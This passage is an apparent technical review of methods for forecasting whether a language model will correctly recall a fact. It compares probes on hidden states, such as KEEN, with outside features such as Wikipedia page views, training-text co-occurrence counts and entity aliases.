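# Predicting whether a language model will recall a fact: activations compared with input features

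## What is predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of writing. In the process, the weights come to store many facts. A user can therefore ask which instrument Elvis Presley played, supply no documents, and often get the right answer. Answering from the weights alone is called closed-book recall. It also fails often, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Predicting these failures before the model answers would let a system look the fact up or decline to reply, and would show developers which subjects need more training.

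Researchers predict whether a language model will recall a fact in two ways. An activation-based predictor runs the target model (the one whose answers it forecasts) on the question and uses its activations, the numbers computed inside the network, from before any answer appears. An input-based predictor uses information such as the wording of the question or the number of people who look up the entity on Wikipedia, without looking inside the target model.

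### One question on its way through a transformer

The Presley question comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who studied how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, retrieves a fact. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 or 48 of them in the two models that Geva and colleagues examined, and each layer adds two updates:

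h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and m comes from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. A hidden state can therefore depend only on its own token and the ones before it. At the last position, a final matrix converts the top layer's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model selects the first answer token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

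Geva and colleagues cut attention connections at chosen layers and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. In their account, early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name, such as the end of "Presley". Information from the remaining words, which say what the question is about, moves to the last position. Attention in the upper layers then copies the matching attribute there from the subject. Cutting the last position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%, and cutting it off from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%. These findings cover only successful recall, because the study kept only queries that the models answered correctly. The models were GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now old and small.

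The enriched subject vector is an obvious place to look for signs of knowledge. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) give the model the phrase "This document describes" followed by an entity's name. They take the hidden state at the last entity token, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. Because the model has not yet seen a question, the same vector is used for every question about the entity, so it cannot distinguish an easy question about Napoleon from a hard one.

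Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, take activations from the last question token, after the model has processed the whole question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses the last position of the prompt, which in a chat model may include formatting after the question. Kazei notes that a single linear projection turns the top-layer vector there into the scores for the first answer token. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use "the first position of the answer". That phrase could mean the position that produces the first answer token, which is the same as Kazei's, or the position that this token occupies, by which time the model has already chosen it. They define their task as prediction before the answer exists,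 which favours the first meaning.

The task changes after the end of the prompt, because a state at the end of the answer depends on both the question and the answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reads activations at both the last prompt token and the last answer token. It uses the first to test whether the model already encodes a coming error, and the second to test whether the representation of a finished answer reveals that answer's faults.

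Input-based predictors use features computed without the model's activations. Gottesman and Geva measure an entity's popularity by its total Wikipedia page views from 2000 to 2023. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues pass the question through a commercial embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers representing the question's meaning. Seo and colleagues use a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, while the model whose answers they forecast has 8 billion. Kazei's simplest text baseline only weights the words that occur in the question.

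### How a recall label comes about

Every trained predictor needs examples with a recall label, which records whether the model answered the question correctly. Usually the model answers greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. A grader then compares that answer with a list of accepted ones. If the model instead samples its tokens at random, it may be right on one run and wrong on the next, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out that no classifier can then predict the label perfectly. The share of correct answers across several runs is a steadier target.

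The main weakness is the grading, because string matching often rejects answers that people accept and rarely accepts answers that people reject. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the stored answer is "8 September 2010" and the model writes "September 8, 2010", so the match fails. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded from manual grading that exact matching severely underestimates accuracy, mostly because of variations in form, and that the stored answer lists tend to lack plausible answers. Seo and colleagues cite a dataset that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics", which is also true, is labeled wrong.

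Random grading errors would pull every predictor's score towards chance. Errors like the Bernoulli one do more harm because they cluster on questions with several right answers. A predictor can learn to recognise those questions from their wording and score well by predicting the grader's mistakes.

Looser grading has the opposite problem of accepting wrong answers. On 200 question–answer pairs with human labels, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, accepted many wrong answers, while a language model acting as judge came much closer to the human verdicts. The pairs deliberately included cases where the two graders disagreed, so the result shows which grader is better but gives little indication of their error rates on ordinary data. *DRIFT* (2026) also replaces string matching with a model judge, giving GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and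 the model's answer. This method is now common but imperfect. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) checked automated labels against 900 human-annotated pairs and found that they agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two humans agreed with each other. This is partly because some labels measure whether an answer is faithful to the reference, while others measure whether it is true. Strict faithfulness labels mostly err by rejecting answers that contain no false claim.

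A study must also decide how to label refusals. On the 784 questions of Kazei's benchmark, the model Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. If a two-way label counts refusals as wrong answers, a predictor can improve its score by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Kazei's grader labels the three outcomes separately. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, but a second, stricter grader with web search agreed with it fairly well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Separately, 400 of the 784 reference answers remain unverified.

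### Three targets

So far the target has been one question. Gottesman and Geva forecast two coarser quantities. The first is average accuracy on an entity:

y = (number of questions about the entity answered correctly) / (number asked)

The dataset has an average of 5.3 generated questions for each of 3,472 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question has several phrasings, and the model gets credit if its answer to at least one of them contains any accepted alias of the correct answer. This rule is generous because it gives the model extra attempts. Pythia 12B, one of the target models, scores 0.67 on 12 questions about George Washington.

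The second target is the factuality of a longer text. The model writes a person's biography, and a tool called FActScore splits it into separate claims and checks each against the person's Wikipedia page. The target is the share of claims that the page supports. For Washington's biography, which had 35 claims, the share was 0.74.

The three targets measure different things. With five questions per entity, average accuracy moves in steps of 0.2, so some of a predictor's error comes from the coarseness of that scale. In a free biography, the model's output determines which facts come up, and a fact that it would get wrong under direct questioning may never appear. A predictor that does well on entity averages may still be poor at predicting which questions about Washington the model will answer correctly.

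### Probes and the scores they get

To build a probe, a researcher stores a hidden state for each training question along with its recall label, then fits a small classifier or regression that maps one to the other. The target model itself stays fixed. A linear probe has the form

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w · h is a weighted sum of the entries, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability of a correct answer. Gottesman and Geva use this form without the constant and fit it to entity averages by minimising squared error.

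Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a still simpler version. They average the hidden states of the questions that the model answered correctly, average those of the questions that it got wrong, and let w be the difference between the two averages. With μ as the midpoint between them, the score is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

which measures how far a new state lies along the line from "wrong" to "right". Since every layer has its own hidden states, someone must also choose a layer, and they set aside 10,000 questions for that purpose alone. Picking the best layer on the test questions flatters the probe. Kazei, who reports the peak over 29 layers against the best of four text baselines, warns that the margin would come out slightly positive even if the states held no signal.

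Predictions for single questions are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a predictor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions that the model will answer correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it will get wrong. Of the four pairs of one correct and one incorrect case, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance performance is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would not change it.

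Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as a forecast of "will be correct". With a cut-off of 0.5, the same predictor gets two of its four forecasts right, and with a cut-off of 0.3 it gets three. Accuracy also depends on how common each outcome is, so it should be compared with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always forecasting the more common outcome. On Kazei's questions, always forecasting "not correct" is right 70% of the time. Using only the question text, Seo and colleagues' small encoder forecast whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly with 82% accuracy on the SimpleQuestion dataset and 73% on ParaRel. LLaMA-3-8B fails on about 80% of SimpleQuestion and about 46% of ParaRel, so the majority-class baselines are about 80% and 54%. Although the encoder's accuracy was higher on SimpleQuestion, its AUROC was higher on ParaRel (0.83, against 0.68 on SimpleQuestion).

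For targets that are shares, such as accuracy on an entity, Gottesman and Geva report Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line. A predictor that gave every entity half its true accuracy would still have a correlation of 1, which is a reason to report squared error as well, as they do. Unlike AUROC, Pearson correlation can change even when the predictor ranks entities in the same order. For example, page views differ enormously between a film star and a village, and taking their logarithm changes the correlation but not the ranking.

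### The question already contains whatever the activations contain

It is natural to suppose that activations must hold something about the model's knowledge that the question lacks. In the strict sense of information theory they cannot. Once the weights are fixed, the same input always produces the same hidden state, so h = f(x) for some function f. The data processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) brought to the study of probes, then applies:

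I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

The mutual information I between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing the question x can reduce its mutual information with the recall label Y but can't increase it. With greedy answers and a consistent grader, the label is a function of the question. Information theory permits a predictor of any size, including one that runs a full copy of the target model.

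The hidden state at the end of the prompt apparently loses nothing either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely yield different last-token states. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, randomly drawn starting weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Exceptions exist, such as two tokens that share an identical embedding, and rounding the weights to low precision can create others, but billions of comparisons on six models turned up no collision. If the state identifies the prompt, the two sides of the inequality are equal. (A state at the last entity token is another matter, since it contains nothing of the words that follow.)

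Mutual information is the wrong measure for comparing the two kinds of predictor. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why with an example. If every sentence has its own arbitrary serial number, that number carries as much mutual information about any property of the sentence as a neural network's representation does, but it is nearly useless for prediction.

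Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a better one. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes, and measure the uncertainty that the best member of the family leaves:

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the predictor f gave to the outcome that occurred, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, when the predictor receives no input. If the model answers half of all questions correctly, the best forecast without input is 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit per question. If the best linear probe gives the true outcome a probability of 0.8 each time, the loss falls to about 0.32 bits, so the hidden state supplies about 0.68 bits of information that linear probes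 can use.

Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext determines the plaintext, but a reader with ordinary computing power learns something only after decryption. A transformer's layers can similarly make the information in a question easier to use. So when a linear probe on hidden states beats a linear predictor on word counts, the target model's computation has put the relevant information into a form that a weighted sum can use. This result isn't evidence that the question lacked that information, and a stronger text encoder might close the gap.

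The number of training examples might matter too. The definition by Xu and colleagues uses the best predictor in the family, regardless of how many labelled questions it takes to find it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, take the amount of data into account. They find that with very little data, a learner given a high-dimensional representation can overfit and predict worse than one given no representation. Their tasks were grammatical, such as part-of-speech tagging, but the result should carry over to predicting recall. With a few dozen labelled questions, a single number such as page views could well predict recall better than a probe with 4,096 weights.

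A probe may also lose to a text predictor and still contribute something that the text predictor lacks. Hewitt and colleagues test for this by training one predictor on a baseline B alone and another on B together with the hidden state. The gain estimates

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

that is, what h adds for this family of predictors once they already have B.

Input-based predictors can also carry information about the target model. The text predictors that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call assessors receive only a question embedding that is independent of the target model, but they train on that model's recall labels. If the model is strong in science and weak in history, the assessor learns this. *HARISSA* (2026) therefore draws too sharp a distinction when it says that a classifier on question text learns which questions are hard in general, while the hidden state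 before the answer also reflects what the particular model knows. A text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on the medical questions of MedQA, where difficulty depends, on *HARISSA*'s reading, on whether the model knows the fact. That is plausible, but the 0.53 also depends on the encoder and its training data. A gap between a probe and an assessor does not cleanly separate question information, which any competent reader could take from the question, from model-specific information, which depends on this model's own knowledge, because each predictor can use some of both. By contrast, nobody fits raw page views to a model's answers, so they rank entities in the same order for every model.

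## Predicting recall from popularity, training frequency and other outside features

The easiest way to predict whether a model will recall a fact is to look up how many views the Wikipedia page of the entity in the question gets. A high count predicts a correct answer. Page views are a proxy for how much text about the entity was in the model's training data, because people tend to read about the same things that others write about.

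Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built the PopQA dataset to test this in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. It has about 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata facts of 16 relation types, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, with one fixed wording for each type. PopQA includes many obscure entities, whereas earlier question sets mostly covered famous ones. The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's now long-superseded GPT-3 davinci-003, answered about 35% of the questions correctly.

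For almost every relation type, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the subject's monthly page views. The correlation between log page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and only about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models improved mostly on popular entities. Davinci-003 beat the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX by ten percentage points on PopQA overall, but by only three (19% against 16%) on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects.

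A correlation of 0.4 is useful, but it explains only 16% of the variation between questions. The relation type explains some of the rest. For example, the models did well on questions that ask which country a place is in, however popular the place was. Mallen and colleagues suspect the models were guessing, since a place's name often hints at its country.

### A threshold on page views

Mallen and colleagues used the trend to decide when to look things up. If the entity's page views fall below a threshold, the system searches Wikipedia and adds the best passage to the prompt. Otherwise the model answers from memory. Because relation types differ so much, each has its own threshold.

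An invented example shows the two kinds of error. Suppose a model answers 370 of 1,000 questions about film directors correctly, and the threshold is 5,000 monthly page views. Of the 400 questions above the threshold, the model gets 280 right and 120 wrong. Of the 600 below it, the model gets 90 right and 510 wrong. The rule predicts 790 outcomes correctly, compared with 630 for always predicting a wrong answer. The 120 false positives are wrong answers that reach the user without a search. The 90 false negatives are searches for facts that the model could already recall.

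If the threshold rises to 50,000 views and the model answers 90 of the 100 questions above it correctly, false positives fall from 120 to 10, but false negatives rise from 90 to 280. The rule then forecasts only 710 outcomes correctly, though a developer who mostly wants to avoid wrong answers might still prefer the higher threshold.

Unnecessary searches can also make answers worse, because a bad passage can mislead the model. With one common search system, davinci-003 answered 24% of PopQA questions correctly both with and without a passage, 17% only with it, 10% only without it, and 49% neither way. Always searching therefore gives 41%, never searching gives 34%, and searching only when it helps would give 51%. Mallen and colleagues' best system combined search with background passages written by the model itself. It reached 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above the best system without a threshold.

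These gains are only indirect evidence of how well recall can be forecast. Mallen and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise final accuracy, which depends on the search engine as well as the model. The 49% of questions that the model gets wrong with or without a search don't affect this accuracy, whichever side of the threshold they fall on. Smaller models gained little from the rule because their memory was seldom more reliable than a search, so searching was nearly always best.

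### Counting the fact instead of the entity

A lot of text about an entity may never mention the fact in question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) therefore counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the answer. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to database entries. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

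The counts tracked accuracy closely. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the question's entity and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts were noisy. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They still predicted accuracy better than counts of documents mentioning only the question's entity or only the answer. Those simpler counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents.

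Questions about rare facts may simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues counter that human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so their results don't rule out that these questions are harder to answer from memory.

Their retraining experiment is much better evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. For the second run, they took a sample of questions and removed every document that mentioned both entities for any of them, which was about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, but hardly changed on those that had lost few, because the original model had mostly got those wrong too. Since the questions were the same in both runs, their difficulty can't explain the drop.

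Computing fact frequency requires knowing the answer. A system that can search for documents about Dante and Florence already has the answer "Florence", so it doesn't need to predict whether the model will recall it. Researchers can use fact frequency to explain past successes and failures, but a working system can use only the entity and relation in the question. Mallen and colleagues chose page views partly for this reason.

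Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, compared fact frequency with page views as predictors of recall, using models whose training text they controlled. They trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after labelling the entities mentioned in every article, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. They split the articles into chunks for training and measured a fact's frequency as the number of chunks that mention both its subject and its answer.

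On PopQA, the number of chunks that mention both the subject and the answer tracked the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy better than the number that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, or the page views of either one. The same pattern appeared in models trained on broader data. The LMEnt models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of PopQA overall. Always predicting that such a model will fail would therefore be right about 93% of the time.

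The careful labelling matters because searching for names as strings finds many wrong passages. "Buffalo", for example, can mean a city, a football team or an animal. As Gottesman and colleagues retrieved more chunks for an entity, at least 97% of those found through the labels were about that entity. The share dropped to 27% for a string search that ignored capital letters and included all known aliases.

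Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested how well frequency alone predicts recall. They tested OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during its training. They measured each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its object. After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between log frequency and the probability of recall was 0.93.

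That number is not comparable to the 0.4 for page views, although it looks much better. Mallen and colleagues correlated popularity with whether each individual answer was right or wrong. A probability of recall has to be estimated by averaging over groups of facts, which removes most of the variation that a predictor for single questions has to deal with.

For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cut-off that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from the rest. In English the cut-off was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Only 7 of the errors were facts below the cut-off that OLMo recalled, and the other 208 or so were facts that met the cut-off but that it got wrong. OLMo's accuracy in English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly rose afterwards, so always predicting recall would do nearly as well as using the cut-off.

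In Catalan, the errors were mostly of the opposite kind. With a cut-off of 2,506 documents, accuracy was 63%, and 384 of about 443 errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, in which the model learned the fact from English text and could also produce it in Catalan. The best cut-offs ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so a threshold fitted in one language can't simply be reused in another. Part of this range may come from the counting method, because names such as "France" and "Paris" have the same spelling in English and French, which mixes the counts for the two languages.

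### The name that the question uses

People and organisations often have several names, but their page-view count is the same whichever name a question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts while changing only the subject's name. Their dataset, RedirectQA, covers 14,672 facts and takes alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Pythia 12B correctly called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The same model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

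In a preliminary test on PopQA with added redirect names, changing the entity's name changed whether Pythia 12B answered correctly in 23.7% of question pairs. A predictor that uses only the entity and the relation gives both questions in a pair the same forecast, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the model answers only one correctly. Its error rate across all pairs is therefore at least about 12%, however good its popularity data are. On RedirectQA, small spelling changes affected correctness least often, and initialisms were especially difficult.

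Nishida and colleagues then asked which frequency matters more, that of the entity under all its names or that of the exact name in the question. The two tend to rise together, so they used partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after a linear fit has removed what a third explains:

ρ(entity frequency, accuracy | name frequency)

For Pythia 12B, the partial correlation was 0.14 for entity frequency, given name frequency, and 0.07 for name frequency, given entity frequency. With the official Wikipedia name, the two values were 0.15 and −0.01, so the frequency of the official name adds almost nothing once the entity's total frequency is known. With alternative names, both frequencies usually contribute, and in the largest model, OLMo 2 32B, the frequency of the exact name mattered more (0.11, against 0.07 for entity frequency).

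These correlations are all small, and they come from only about 4,300 of the roughly 30,000 fact-name combinations, because Nishida and colleagues had to drop every case in which the entity linker never found the name in the training text. Still, the result supports the usual practice of counting an entity under all its names, as long as the questions use official names.

### Does popularity affect storage or access?

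*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) argues that current models have mostly stored rare facts but often can't retrieve them, whereas Mallen et al. and Kandpal et al. describe rare facts as ones the model failed to memorise. The paper tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the passage that leads up to it, can supply the fact either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed after it. An encoded fact counts as recalled if the model can also answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the fact's object and two for its subject. The model has to get more than half of its gradable attempts right on each question.

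The study compared facts from the least-read fifth of pages with facts from the most-read fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. All the leading models showed the same pattern. Smaller models, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had much larger encoding gaps, which fits the study's broader finding that making a model bigger mainly improves what it stores.

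Multiplying these figures gives Gemini-3-Pro a failure rate of about 40% on rare facts and 16% on popular ones. About 5 points of the 24-point difference come from facts it never stored, and 19 from stored facts it can't recall.

Two features of the comparison make recall look worse than storage. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. An encoding rate of 99.5% also leaves little room for a large gap in percentage points. In relative terms, popularity affects storage more than recall, since failures to encode are 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones, while failures to recall are only 2.4 times as common. So few storage failures are left that the conclusion that most errors come from recall still holds, but popularity continues to affect what a model stores.

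Popularity can therefore remain a useful predictor even when a model has stored nearly everything, but its usefulness also depends on how the model answers. When Gemini-3-Pro could reason before answering, its recall of stored facts improved by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. If a model reasons before answering, a popularity threshold fitted to its immediate answers would send too many questions to the search engine.

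### Combining many outside features

A system can use more than one outside feature. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 27 of them to decide whether LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct needed a search. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text in the prompt.) The features form seven groups:

- graph: how many facts a knowledge graph holds about the entities in the question
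- popularity: Wikipedia page views of those entities
- frequency: how often the entities occur in a reference text collection, and how rare the question's rarest phrase is
- knowledgability: a score for how well the language model claims to know each entity
- question type: the probability of each of nine types, such as counting, comparing or yes/no
- question complexity: how many reasoning steps the question needs
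- context relevance: how likely the retrieved text is to be relevant, and how long it is

When a question has several entities, the popularity features are the minimum, maximum and mean of their page views. The paper's title is slightly misleading, because the knowledgability scores come from asking the language model about each entity in advance and storing its replies. This avoids an extra model call when a question arrives, but every new model requires new scores.

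The test used 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD need one fact each, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue need several. Marina and colleagues compared their classifiers with methods that measure the model's uncertainty, for example by the entropy of its token probabilities, and with systems like DRAGIN that can search repeatedly while the model writes. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, then model calls and searches per question.

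| Method | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 / 1.0 / 0 | 31.8 / 1.0 / 0 | 63.6 / 1.0 / 0 |
| Always search | 49.6 / 1.0 / 1.00 | 37.4 / 1.0 / 1.00 | 61.0 / 1.0 / 1.00 |
| Maximum token entropy | 50.6 / 1.7 / 0.58 | 37.6 / 2.0 / 0.95 | 65.0 / 1.2 / 0.22 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 / 4.5 / 2.24 | 45.6 / 5.8 / 2.92 | 66.6 / 4.1 / 2.06 |
| Popularity | 49.8 / 1.0 / 0.92 | 35.6 / 1.0 / 0.84 | 63.2 / 1.0 / 0.15 |
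| Question type | 49.6 / 1.0 / 0.88 | 35.6 / 1.0 / 0.74 | 64.0 / 1.0 / 0.29 |
| Knowledgability | 49.6 / 1.0 / 0.95 | 38.4 / 1.0 / 0.89 | 63.0 / 1.0 / 0.28 |
| Perfect choice | 60.8 / 1.6 / 0.55 | 50.0 / 1.7 / 0.68 | 73.6 / 1.4 / 0.36 |

Marina and colleagues conclude that outside features match the accuracy of uncertainty methods with less computation. Outside features do require fewer model calls, with one per question against 1.2 to 2.0 for the uncertainty methods and far more for some of the repeated-search systems. The claim about accuracy needs more care, because neither kind of method does much better than the best fixed policy of always or never searching. On Natural Questions, the popularity classifier searches for 92% of the questions and scores 0.2 points more than always searching. On TriviaQA, where searching hurts on average, it rarely searches and scores 0.4 points less than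 never searching. The classifier has mostly learned which policy suits the dataset. Choosing perfectly for each question would add about 10 points on each dataset.

Differences this small are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 questions, one percentage point is five questions.

Combining features helped little. On MuSiQue, the classifier with all the outside features reached 12.2% accuracy, against 10.6% for the best uncertainty method, a difference of eight questions. On the other datasets, it did worse than the best single group of features. Adding uncertainty features raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points over the best combination of outside features on five datasets and did not change it on MuSiQue. But the classifier with both kinds of feature beat the best outside-only classifier, whether single-group or combined, only on TriviaQA. Marina and colleagues interpret this as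 a sign that the two kinds of feature can replace each other and add little when combined, which fits the strong correlations they found between the two kinds.

Another problem with the combinations is that they all searched for every question, presumably because they include context relevance, which a system can compute only after it has retrieved something. Context relevance may help a system decide whether to use a passage, but by then the search has already happened.

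None of this is a direct test against activation-based predictors. Most of the uncertainty methods use the model's output probabilities or compare several of its answers, so they work only after the model starts writing. The scores depend on the search engine, as with the page-view rule.

### Where outside features fail

Frequency counts require the training text, which the developers of most leading models do not publish. Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate GPT-3's counts by scaling up those from a small public corpus, and they put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by document count in five public corpora, the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. This supports using one corpus to rank facts for a model trained on another, at least for the fairly common facts that trivia questions ask about. A cutoff expressed as a number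 of documents would still have to be refitted.

Page views are easy to obtain for any entity with a Wikipedia page, but they measure attention at a particular time. If an athlete becomes famous after a model's training data ends, her page views will rise even though the model has read almost nothing about her. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on time and may not match how often people write about an entity.

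A popularity score is also the same for every question about an entity, so it gives the same forecast for a film star's occupation as for her father's name. Separate thresholds for each relation type partly fix this. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, used the frequency of both the entity and the relation to decide when to search. They found that models can retain popular relations of less common entities, which a rule based only on the entity's popularity would miss.

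A popularity rule can give the same fact two different scores, depending on the direction of the question. It uses the band's popularity if a user asks where Oasis played its first gig, but the club's popularity if the user asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that direction affects recall too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order.

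Models fail to recall some common facts and do recall some rare ones, however accurate the counts are. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark that divides entities by popularity, GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of the general-knowledge questions about the most popular group, and 46% of those about an even more popular subset. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the LMEnt models show the same pattern with reliable counts. Gottesman and colleagues compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. The model had learned 8% of the facts that appeared no more than ten times between those checkpoints, and had forgotten 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times.

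The form of the mentions, which a plain count ignores, may explain part of this. Among very frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of chunks that named both entities explicitly, as in "Donald Trump" instead of "the 47th president".

Popularity may also matter less for models trained on far more text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models something false, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models kept to their memorised answer more often when the country's name was more common in ordinary text. The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the Pythia models.

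This experiment measures how strongly a model favors a fact when the prompt contradicts it, not whether the model can recall the fact when asked plainly. Capitals are also among the easiest facts. Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the exception. Heavily trained models may store even rare entities so well that frequency no longer makes a difference, or the word frequencies, which come from public text, may poorly reflect what Qwen3 was trained on. We can't tell which is right without the training data.

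## Probing the model's representation of the entity

A probe on the target model's hidden states can rank entities differently for each model, whereas page views give the same ranking for every model, even though models are trained on different text. Once trained, the probe doesn't need Wikipedia or the model's training text. The best-known probe of this kind is KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), by Gottesman and Geva, which predicts how much a model can recall about an entity using only the model's hidden states for the entity's name.

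### How KEEN works

Gottesman and Geva take the hidden state at the last token of the name. They put the phrase "This document describes" before the name because hidden states at the first position in a text often behave oddly. They use three layers about three quarters of the way up the model (layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32 in LLaMA2 7B).

They then rescale every entry of each layer's vector to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values that this entry takes across a set of entities:

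ĥ = (h − min) / (max − min)

If an entry ranges from −2 to 6, for example, a value of 0 becomes 0.25. The probe's input z is the average of the three rescaled vectors and has 4,096 entries for LLaMA2 7B. The forecast is f(z) = σ(θ · z). The weights θ are fitted by minimizing squared error against either the model's accuracy on questions about the entity or the share of supported claims in a biography. Gottesman and Geva also tried leaving out σ, but the forecasts then clustered around 0.5.

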